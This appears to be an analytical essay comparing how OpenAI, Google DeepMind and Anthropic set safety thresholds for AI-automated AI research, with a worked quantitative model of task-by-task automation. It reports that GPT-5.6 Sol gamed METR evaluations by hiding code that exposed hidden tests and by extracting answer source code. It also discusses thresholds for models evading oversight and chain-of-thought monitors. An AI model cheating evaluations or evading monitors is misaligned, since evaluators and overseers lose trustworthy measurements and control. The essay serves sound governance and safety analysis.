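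In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, after a brief and fairly vague prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol found the training settings, selected the GPUs and ran the training script. An OpenAI employee later put the result in context. A researcher might hand this kind of work to a mid-career engineer, though it is not the same as inventing a training method. In September, OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

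OpenAI's mid-August figure was 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. An assistant for every researcher would supply one workday for each human workday, so by a simple count OpenAI's researchers had three assistants each about three weeks before the company placed GPT-6 Astra below High. That count is probably wrong, but to show this, OpenAI would need to know how many days of agent effort are worth one day of an engineer's work, and the framework does not include a conversion rate.

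OpenAI's findings could still be correct. The early signs of self-improvement could amount to less help than an assistant would give, and the one successful training run could be an exception. But it is quite possible that researchers were already getting as much help as an assistant would give by the summer, and the published test scores don't rule this out.

OpenAI has handled cybersecurity differently. The day after results for a new model came in, it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, based on both evaluations and expert judgement. If OpenAI took the same approach to the High threshold, then to rule out High it would have to show that AI was giving researchers less help than an assistant would, and records of how they use AI would be as relevant as test scores.

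### The case against Critical

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the LessWrong post from May 2026 mentioned earlier, is about the Critical threshold, not High. The critic argues that OpenAI can't measure this threshold, would recognise too late that a model had reached it, makes that judgement without outsiders, and could relax its safeguards anyway.

The critic argues that the lagging indicator would be met too late. If "several months" means six, AI progress at five times the 2024 pace would bring 30 months' worth of progress before the threshold was met, which the critic rounds up to about three years. If it means three, the figure is 15 months. But the critic generously assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold. If it rose steadily over a year, that year alone would bring another three years' worth of progress. The critic also dismisses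 the leading indicator, because there would be little time left to prepare once an agent was already better than the best human scientists.

This criticism is largely right, though the critic overlooks two parts of the framework that partly answer it. OpenAI requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical, and the framework sets a lower threshold, High, before Critical. But the forecasts are only as reliable as the measurements behind them, and reaching High doesn't oblige OpenAI to slow down.

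The critic points out that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or specify how long "several months" is. The post also cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly better methods improve the efficiency of pre-training, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critic suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be hard to detect with that much uncertainty.

That goes too far, because the top of the interval is only about three times the bottom. Even if the true figure were 14.3 months, a fivefold acceleration would cut it to under three, well outside the interval. A doubling would be much easier to miss, since a trend that sped up from 14 months to seven would stay inside the interval. The post compares OpenAI's fivefold threshold unfavourably with Anthropic's twofold one, but a lower threshold gives an earlier warning that is harder to tell apart from noise. The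 critic's stronger point is that many recent gains come from later stages of training, where measurements are worse. A few months is also a short time in which to estimate any new rate.

The layout of the November system card also supports the critic. OpenAI gives separate sets of evaluations for Critical capability in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it gives a set for High and some "additional informational assessments", but none labelled as a test for Critical.

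The complaint about outside evaluators is also justified. For GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested biological and cyber capabilities and the model's tendency to underperform on purpose, but nobody outside OpenAI tested self-improvement. The GPT-6 Astra card again includes only OpenAI's own self-improvement evaluations, although SecureBio tested the model on biology and Irregular tested it on cybersecurity. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in third parties when it decides a release warrants it.

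The clause the critic calls an escape hatch lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. The clause affects what OpenAI does after a model crosses a threshold, so it doesn't affect whether the company would detect the crossing.

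### Halting at a two-month time horizon

The critic proposes as a remedy that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months, with an independent body making the judgement. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference would accept. Assuming that time horizons double about every three and a half months, the critic estimates that developers have roughly two years to prepare.

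The proposal has clear advantages over Critical. It contains a number, outsiders could check it, and OpenAI would have committed to it in advance. The critic admits that two months is somewhat arbitrary and cares more that OpenAI makes some definite commitment.

Within weeks, though, METR (2026) ran into a problem with this measure. When it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon before release, the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. An evaluator can count such runs as failures, count them as successes or leave them out. That choice could put the result above or below a fixed threshold, and so determine whether a halt worth billions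 of dollars is triggered.

The units also matter, because two months is about 350 hours of work for a person with a normal job but about 1,460 calendar hours. The difference is roughly two doublings, or seven months of warning at the rate the critic assumes. An independent body could fix both problems by publishing its rules beforehand.

A more basic problem is that a time horizon measures how long a task AI can complete by itself, and piecemeal automation can keep each task short. A company could divide a two-month project into about forty one-day pieces, have AI do each one, and leave people to connect them. AI would then do nearly all of the work with a time horizon of days. The proposed limit might improve on the Critical threshold, but it wouldn't replace the High threshold.

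The independent judge is the better half of the proposal, and OpenAI could adopt it without the two-month limit. An outside body with access to OpenAI's records could assess the High threshold just as well as the Critical one, and for High it would be examining help that researchers already get. It would need more freedom than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

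### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI uses a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its upper two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat High and Critical almost word for word. But it treats self-improvement as one source of "loss of control", and the tiers for that risk mention neither an assistant for every researcher nor a fivefold acceleration. The threshold most sensitive to piecemeal automation therefore appears only in the framework that OpenAI keeps for its own purposes.

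The nearest equivalent is Tier 2, for a model whose impact is broadly like that of an expert doing complex, sustained tasks. OpenAI says such a model "may still have relative strengths and weaknesses", which fits the uneven way AI takes over research. But the Tier 2 description also includes the ability to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read the model's chain of thought. If Tier 2 requires both, an AI that can't reliably evade detection could do most of OpenAI's research without reaching it.

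The document also describes a useful precaution. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. OpenAI can still choose whether to involve outside experts.

The most relevant addition provides for updating safety reports between releases. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because it has changed how it uses a model or builds it into its own systems. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. These updates matter because system cards come out with new models, but a research staff can hand over a great deal of work to a model it already has.

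## Google DeepMind: faster progress than in the past, or a fully automated team

Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's High threshold. It has two thresholds for automated research. AI meets one when it has already made AI progress much faster, and the other when it can do all of a research team's work. In October 2026, the company reported that AI was writing most of its production code but that its research as a whole had not sped up significantly. Google DeepMind therefore has evidence of piecemeal automation and publishes some of it, but that kind of evidence does not trigger any of its thresholds.

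### The acceleration level and the automation level

Both thresholds appear in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out on 17 April. Google calls them critical capability levels, meaning levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Two of them concern machine learning research:

- A model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to accelerate AI development and the result is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates".
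- A model reaches the automation level when it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

Google DeepMind defines the acceleration level in the past tense, so a model reaches that level only after people have used it and progress has sped up. Anthropic can act on an expected doubling, and OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a leading indicator, but Google's definition has neither.

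Google may assess a model too early to find that it has reached the acceleration level. It assesses a new frontier model against its levels before first releasing it, when the model has just finished training and has had little time to speed anything up. Google can also assess models after release, and it reassesses a later version that has gained meaningful new capabilities. But a model can take over more research without changing, as researchers learn to hand it more work.

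The automation level depends heavily on what "any team" means. If it means every team, a company with 50 research teams would still be below the level when AI could replace 49 of them. If it means at least one team, the level is much easier to reach, because AI might replace a small team that prepares training data years before it could replace the others. Google's reasoning favours the first reading. Google recommends exceptional security at this level because someone with the model and enough computing power could reach much more powerful capabilities in a short time, and a model that could replace only the data team wouldn't make that possible.

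On that reading, the automation level is a replacement trigger much like Anthropic's, but stricter about cost, since Anthropic would count models that cost up to five times as much as its staff. On the other reading, the level would detect automation that takes over all of one team's work before moving to the next. On either reading, it would miss AI that does half of every team's work.

### What each level calls for

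Google bases its security recommendations on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, for protecting a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model). At the acceleration level, Google recommends security level 3, which may include controls that stop any one person from accessing the weights alone. At the automation level, it recommends security level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and better protection for data centres. Both are stricter than the "2+" that Google recommends for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

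Google asks for no more than level 3 security at the acceleration level because it thinks a thief who took only the weights would gain less. It expects the speed-up to come from systems of models built into a company's way of working. That is plausible, and it describes piecemeal automation well. It also makes the level harder to apply, because Google has to decide whether a particular model has reached it when the speed-up may have come from several models, new tools and changed habits.

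These security levels are recommendations for the whole industry. Google can accept weaker security for its own model if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same level.

The other main safeguard is a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model reaches either level, an internal governance body has to accept the safety case before Google releases the model or starts a "high-risk" internal deployment. To make the case, Google might restrict what the model can do, monitor and audit it, or train it further to behave as intended. Neither level commits Google to pausing development, because it can continue without a safety case as long as it considers security adequate.

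The rule for internal use dates from September 2025, when Flynn, King and Dragan announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that safety case reviews would extend to "large-scale internal deployments". They reasoned that companies would probably build such models into AI development, where misaligned models could also do harm. The April 2026 text applies the requirement to "high-risk" deployments instead. That could include a small deployment with access to the next model's training code and exclude a very large one that Google considers harmless. For piecemeal automation, access is probably a better criterion than size, but judging risk leaves more to Google's discretion, since outsiders could in principle count users or computing power more easily than they could check that judgement.

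### Early-warning evaluations and tracked levels

Google uses early-warning evaluations to try to detect when a model is getting close to a critical level. These test the model on specific scenarios of harm, with suitable tools and extra computing power, so that the results reflect the systems people will probably build with it. For each critical level, Google also sets an "alert threshold", meant to warn it if a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses how close the model is to the critical level, consults inside and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. If the level still looks distant and the risks acceptable, the plan may include changing the threshold.

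For AI research, the framework says Google "may" also use information about how much it has accelerated its own work. With weapons, outsiders might try much harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous capability, so the tests have to be conservative. But Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does. This is a good argument for using a company's own records, and OpenAI could have applied it to its High threshold. Alert thresholds could also detect piecemeal automation if Google set one at, say, AI doing half of the research tasks. The framework requires neither that threshold nor the use of information about Google's own progress.

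In April 2026, Google added a second kind of early threshold, the tracked capability level, for risks that are significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, explains that an alert threshold indicates that a model may be approaching a critical level, while a tracked level is a separate threshold with its own risk assessment and safeguards. Partial automation of research would therefore fit naturally under a tracked level.

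Google DeepMind has only two tracked levels, and neither measures a model's ability to do AI research. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, and belongs to the same risk domain as the two research levels. A model reaches it when it can discover and use details of its own situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

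A model doesn't need to be useful for research to reach this level, and one that did 70% of Google's research could stay below it if it was bad at evading oversight. The level addresses part of the danger that AI will shape its successors. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk internal deployments, and adds safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. But the GovAI commentary calls the definition "notably vague" and points out that it's unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model had reached it.

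Google could have added a tracked level for research quite easily. It made its tracked level for weapons by lowering the harm in the critical level from severe to significant. The same method would give a level for AI that has moderately accelerated progress, or that can do most of a team's work.

### The October finding on Gemini 4 Argon

In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google assessed the overall risks from machine learning research and found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some components of the research while people remained involved. The report is the primary source behind Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model, on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

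The first finding concerns the rate of progress. If AI hasn't significantly accelerated research, Argon can't have reached the acceleration level. The second concerns the share of tasks, so it describes piecemeal automation. Google deserves credit for reporting this finding, since none of its levels depends on it. Decrypt gives the main figures.

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code. Like Anthropic's figure for Claude, this shows that AI now does most of the coding, but it doesn't measure how much faster research has become. It may also leave out some coding, because production code is the software a company relies on day to day, and researchers write a lot of short-lived code to try out ideas.

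About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute to them. This figure measures how many changes involved a person, not how much work the person did, so a company could automate nine-tenths of the remaining human work without changing it. Suppose people spend an hour on each of 88 changes out of 100. If AI improves over the next year until each of those changes needs only six minutes of guidance, human work falls from 88 hours to less than nine, but the figure is still 88%.

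The other 12% is more informative because it measures how often AI made a change without that kind of help. If those changes used to take as much work as the average one and now take no human time, that by itself lets people get through the coding only about 1.14 times as fast (1 divided by 0.88). But AI is presumably saving time on the other changes too. If changes are of similar size and AI writes more than half of the code, at least 38% of all code is AI-written code in changes where a person was still involved. Much of the automation is therefore in work that Google counts as needing people. A record of human hours per change, over several months, would be more useful than the 88%.

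Google DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Of all the figures, this is the most directly relevant to the acceleration level, and it's fairly strong evidence that progress wasn't accelerating sharply in the months before October. We can infer little from it about how much AI contributed, because AI may have been making up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. The index also lags behind the research, since an improvement that researchers make with AI's help shows up only after a model that uses it has finished training.

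Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. One model above a trend line could be noise, so Argon's score alone doesn't show that progress is accelerating. But Google's explanation is hard to check. To rule out a contribution from AI, Google would need to estimate how much the extra computing power should have raised the score and see whether it rose by more than that. Even then, part of the organisational investment may have gone into making AI more useful to researchers, in which case the effects of the investment and of AI overlap.

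The finding also became outdated quickly. Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, about two weeks after Argon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, thought Carbon looked like a large leap and wrote that it largely invalidated his look at Argon's safety documents. Developers can't train a frontier model from scratch in two weeks, so Carbon was probably well into development when the report on Argon came out. Google's researchers may already have had a better assistant than the one in the report.

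### "Recursive self-improvement" in November

In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Seven weeks earlier, the company had found no significant acceleration.

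The two statements can both be true. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, it can be a major cause of progress that is no faster than before. AI may also have helped for so long that its contribution is already part of the normal rate. "Recursive self-improvement" also includes using a model to generate or grade training data for the next model, which can happen even if no researcher finishes a project sooner.

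The situation may also have changed between October and November. Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the release of Carbon, and AI may have contributed more to that model than to Argon. In July, Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) had described how its alignment team was preparing for a future in which Gemini models soon "directly drive recursive AI research". The team thought systems that could substantially accelerate AI research were still to come, but close enough to affect its choice of projects. A change by November would fit that expectation. Faster releases would be weak evidence of one, though, because a company can release models more often while improving each of them less.

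The statements are harder to reconcile if the "recent gains" include Argon's. In October, Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing power and organisational investment. That explanation was incomplete if AI's help was also a major factor. A senior executive also has reason to present the company's models as improving themselves, and the company has reason to avoid finding that a model has reached the acceleration level, because that would bring new duties.

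The most likely explanation is that AI was already contributing a good deal in October but had not yet raised the overall rate of progress by an amount Google considered significant. If so, the acceleration level worked as written, and piecemeal automation continued without reaching it.

### An acceleration trigger without a number

Google's threshold requires progress to accelerate "substantially", which could mean 30% faster or three times as fast, whereas Anthropic's requires the pace of progress to double. Google also has to decide how to measure progress, how long a faster pace must last, and how to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips.

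The choice of period for "historical rates" may matter even more. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst quotes Epoch AI's finding that the rate of improvement in frontier models nearly doubled in 2024, which by Popst's reckoning was at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers. A steady pace today could therefore look like a dramatic acceleration compared with the years before 2024, but like no acceleration compared with 2025. Google's definition guards against one mistake here, because it counts only acceleration that results from the use of AI, and the 2024 jump apparently did not.

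Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't fix the baseline for measuring progress. If AI makes progress 20% faster each year, the pace after four years is about 2.1 times the starting pace (1.2⁴), but it is never more than 20% above the previous year's. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would reveal the change, and Google could adopt one without choosing a number for "substantially".

Google has good reasons not to choose a number yet. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report from the American think tank IFP, says that rapid progress towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that people understand less well how much it will accelerate AI capabilities and what risks it might pose. Any number would therefore be partly a guess, and it can look more precise than it is, as OpenAI's fivefold acceleration does. The danger also depends on factors other than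 speed, so a 50% acceleration might be alarming if safety work had stalled but manageable if it had kept pace. An open definition lets Google take such factors into account and act early.

Google can also use the same freedom to act late, so the case for leaving the definition open depends on the process for applying it. The GovAI commentary finds that process underspecified. The framework doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree, and it leaves the role of outside experts vague. Google could keep the word "substantially" and still publish its index, its baseline period and its estimate of AI's contribution, which would make it easier for outsiders to dispute a particular judgement.

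## A worked example: one laboratory automates its research task by task

The developers don't publish enough data to calculate how much of its research any real company could hand over to AI before AI met each threshold, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Under one set of assumptions, AI meets OpenAI's High threshold when it does about half of the work, and Anthropic's acceleration trigger when it does about 94%. Other reasonable assumptions change the second figure substantially. Under some of them, AI could do all of the research without doubling the rate of progress.

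### From delegated tasks to a labour multiplier

Suppose a project used to need 100 hours of a researcher's time, and AI can now do 80 hours' worth of it 20 times as fast as a person. That part takes four hours, and the researcher still spends 20 hours on the rest. The project now takes 24 hours instead of 100, a labour multiplier of about 4.2.

In general, if AI does a share *f* of the work and is *s* times as fast as a person, the labour multiplier is

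L = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here 1 − f is the time people spend on the tasks they keep, and f/s is the time AI takes for the others. With s = 20, L is about 1.9 when AI does 50% of the work, 4.2 at 80%, 6.9 at 90% and 10.3 at 95%. These percentages are shares of the hours the work took before AI.

The speed has to include all the time between handing over a task and having a result the researcher can use. If AI finishes an hour's work in three minutes, s is 20. If the researcher then spends six minutes checking it, the hour's work takes nine minutes and s is about 6.7.

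The tasks that people still do limit the speed of the whole process. Even if AI worked instantly, L could not exceed 1/(1 − f), so a laboratory that had delegated half of its work could at most double its researchers' speed. For the same reason, automating the last tasks raises L the most. In this example, going from 50% to 55% raises L by 10%, while going from 90% to 95% raises it by 49%. A laboratory could therefore see modest gains for years and then a large jump as AI took over the last few tasks.

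### From labour to progress

When researchers work nine times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because they still need computing power to test their ideas and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

Algorithms in the model improve in proportion to the square root of L, to allow for experiments. This treats labour and the computing power for experiments as equally important. Doubling both would double the speed of research, so doubling labour alone raises it by a factor of √2, or 1.41. Cotra (2026) uses the same rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers.

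To allow for the other source of progress, the model has algorithms and computing power each supply half of progress at baseline, as in the example in Anthropic's footnote, where both triple in a year. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, and the supply of chips grows as before. Compared with the baseline, the overall rate of progress is then

½ + ½√L

For this to equal 2, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, so L has to be 9. With s = 20, L reaches 9 when AI does about 94% of the work, measured by the hours it used to take people.

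### Where each threshold falls

| Threshold | Assumed reading | L needed | Share of work AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Researchers work twice as fast | 2 | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | Progress is 1.5 times the baseline | 4 | 79% |
| Anthropic, acceleration trigger | Progress is double the baseline | 9 | 94% |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | Progress is five times the baseline | 81 | Out of reach at s = 20 |
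| Replacement triggers | AI can do every task | – | 100% |

None of the developers defines its threshold in these terms, so every reading in the table is an assumption. Setting L = 2 for High assumes that the assistant gets as much done as the researcher. If a mid-career engineer gets only half as much done, L is 1.5 and AI meets High at 35%. Google's "substantially" could mean 30% faster, which puts the acceleration level at 64%, or three times as fast, which makes the level impossible to reach. The Anthropic row is based on the assumption that progress without AI would have continued at its old rate, and it leaves out the company's option of acting on an expected doubling. The Critical row uses generations of models to measure overall progress. The last row leaves out the cost conditions and takes Google's "any team" to mean every team.

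If AI did all of the laboratory's research, L would be 20 and progress would run at about 2.7 times the baseline. That is far below OpenAI's lagging indicator, a fivefold acceleration, although the laboratory should already have met the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent. Even AI that worked instantly would have to do nearly 99% of the research before progress became five times as fast.

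The gaps between the thresholds also determine how much time a company has to prepare. If AI's share of the work rose by four percentage points a month, the laboratory would reach a doubling of progress about ten months after reaching High, and less than four months after reaching a 1.5-fold acceleration.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following shares:

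| Change | OpenAI High | Google DeepMind, 1.5 times | Anthropic, double |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 79% | 94% |
| Labour counts for more (exponent 0.7 instead of 0.5) | 53% | 66% | 83% |
| Labour counts for less (exponent 0.3) | 53% | 95% | Never |
| Algorithms supply 80% of baseline progress | 53% | 65% | 84% |
| AI works 5 times as fast as people | 63% | 94% | Never |
| AI works 100 times as fast as people | 51% | 76% | 90% |

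The High threshold barely moves because it depends only on how much faster researchers work. The acceleration triggers also depend on how labour turns into progress, which is much less certain. High's stability is an advantage for a threshold meant to give early warning.

The labour exponent is the biggest uncertainty. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested 0.55, which puts Anthropic's doubling at 91%, but there is a case for a lower figure. Economists often infer an input's exponent from its share of spending, on the grounds that a sensible company spends most on what helps most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With an exponent of one third, progress never doubles at s = 20. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour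 can replace computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

In a note, METR researcher Kwa (2026) uses Greenblatt's exponent but expects Anthropic to reach its doubling when researchers are only about 3.5 times as fast. That figure is too low for the current threshold because Anthropic's doubling also includes progress from bigger training runs. With that progress included, the same exponent gives a labour multiplier of 7.4.

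The half-and-half split between algorithms and computing power is easier to defend. Most of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put algorithmic improvement at three- to tenfold a year, while the computing power used for training grows four- or fivefold. Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, which gives algorithms 41% to 62% of the total. As that share rises from 41% to 62%, Anthropic's doubling moves from 96% to 90%. The exception is an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who put the improvement at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. The 2.5-fold figure would move the doubling to 98%.

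Many of those estimates rest on older models, however, and algorithms may have become more important since. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had tended to assume. The 80% in the table is one guess at what "dominated" might mean, and it brings the doubling forward to 84%.

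But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If that means experiments depend more on chips than on researchers, the labour exponent should be lower. With algorithms at 80% and an exponent of 0.3, AI has to do 98% of the work before progress doubles, so Kaplan's point about computing power more than offsets the one about algorithms.

### When progress without AI slows down

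So far, the model has compared progress with a fixed baseline. Suppose instead that, without AI, the laboratory would now progress at only half its old rate. Automating 94% of the work would then only restore the old rate.

That would have satisfied Anthropic's condition on speed before the July 2026 revision, but it no longer does. To reach double the old rate, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast as they would without AI, which requires an L of 49 and is impossible at s = 20. Even if AI did all of the research, progress would be only 1.37 times its old rate, which is also below the 1.5 assumed for Google DeepMind. AI could therefore take over all of the research without meeting either acceleration trigger. Only a replacement trigger would detect this, and only at the very end. High would still be reached at 53%, because a slowdown elsewhere doesn't change how much faster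 researchers work.

A halving of the underlying rate is plausible, since the rate has more than doubled before. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gained about 6 points a year on it before the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and about 14 points a year afterwards. If that jump came from a new training method whose gains eventually run out, the underlying rate could fall by more than half, and AI's help could hide the fall.

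### Do the remaining tasks really hold everything back?

The formula for L assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so faster coding can't relieve a bottleneck in judgement. Real researchers have more freedom. When code is quick to write, they can try ten rough versions of an idea instead of thinking for a week about which one to build.

Kwa uses a more general formula with an "elasticity of substitution", which measures how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, more of one kind can't make up for less of the other, and Kwa's formula becomes the one above. At 1, if AI speeds up a share f of the work, the labour multiplier is s raised to the power f. AI then meets High at 23% instead of 53%, and progress doubles at 73% instead of 94%. At 0.5, the figures are 38% and 86%.

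There is some evidence against the strict version. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and AI helped only with the code, researchers could at most have doubled their output of both, so an eightfold increase in code would be impossible. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5 and that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

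The extra code might be worth less than the old code. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa also describes colleagues generating tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for browsing a project's dependencies. But the strict version holds only if three-quarters of Anthropic's code is padding or work that added nothing to the research. That share seems too high, so the thresholds probably come somewhat earlier than the first table suggests.

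A different simplification makes them come later. In the model, AI is 20 times as fast at every task it takes over, but a company will usually start by handing over the tasks AI does best. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that starts with the low-hanging fruit. Suppose AI is 20 times as fast as people at the first half of the work, five times as fast at the next 30%, and only twice as fast at the 15% after that. When it does 95% of the work, L is 4.8 instead of 10.3, and progress runs at 1.6 times the baseline. If AI is no faster than people at the last 5%, full automation meets the replacement trigger but adds no further speedup, so progress still hasn't doubled.

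### Harder ideas and gradual change

The model also assumes that research stays faster permanently once AI has taken over the work, but faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. In their rough calibration for AI, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year, so effort has to keep tripling to keep progress steady.

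A one-time jump in L may not set off an acceleration trigger. Suppose the laboratory reaches L = 9 overnight and stays there, while its staff and its computing power for experiments keep tripling every year. In the simplest model that fits the calibration, each day's improvement to algorithms is proportional to that day's research effort. The rate of progress doubles at first, but falls to 1.3 times the baseline after six months and 1.14 times after a year. The gain is lasting, since the laboratory's algorithms are more than twice as good as they would have been, but the laboratory has made only about 1.4 years' progress over the whole year. That falls short of Anthropic's definition of doubling, which is two years' progress in one.

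Piecemeal automation is even harder to detect because L rises gradually. If L triples each year, AI's share of the work goes from nothing to 94% in two years, and research effort then grows only 1.5 times as fast as before. In the first table, progress doubles at 94%, but here it is only about 1.24 times the baseline on the day AI reaches that share. If the laboratory reaches 94% in one year instead, progress is 1.4 times the baseline on that day.

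These numbers are loosely calibrated, and the gains would last longer if staff and chips grew more slowly, but the direction is clear. An acceleration trigger responds to how quickly automation is increasing as well as to how much of it there is, so a company could steadily automate nearly all of its research without setting one off. Cotra similarly notes that AI's help at Anthropic has to keep growing just to maintain a faster pace.

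Progress may also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making the code that runs on chips more efficient. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Progress then slows until AI starts to help with something else. A burst of a few months could set off an acceleration trigger just before it ended, or end before a company had enough data to recognise it.

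### Chips for experiments

The square-root rule assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing power, but in the worst case extra labour might not help at all. If every experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power and the chips are already busy, researchers who work nine times as fast only lengthen the queue of experiments. Progress would then stay at its old rate even if AI did all the research work.

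Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to increase its research computing power in proportion. If the example laboratory doubled its experimental computing power on top of normal growth, progress would double when AI did 82% of the work. If it increased that computing power in step with L, progress would double at 70%, and half of the speed-up in algorithms would come from the added computing power.

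The laboratory probably couldn't get those chips by shrinking its main training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Diverting that entire 10% would have increased the computing power for experiments by only a ninth. The agents also need chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of research computing power it used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. At some point, adding agents to speed up the experiments leaves fewer chips to run them.

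Algorithms and training runs aren't fully separate either, since some algorithmic improvements help only at a large scale. A laboratory could discover such methods faster than it could build computers big enough to use them well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this slows progress but expects the effect to be small, given how AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress.

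### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Anthropic's trigger also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues study a version of this question, asking when better models would speed up research enough for AI progress to accelerate without growth in staff or computing power. They calculate that this happens if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

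Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were probably too optimistic. The 9% also describes only people's work, and research needs chips as well. With the square-root rule, the figure falls to about 4%.

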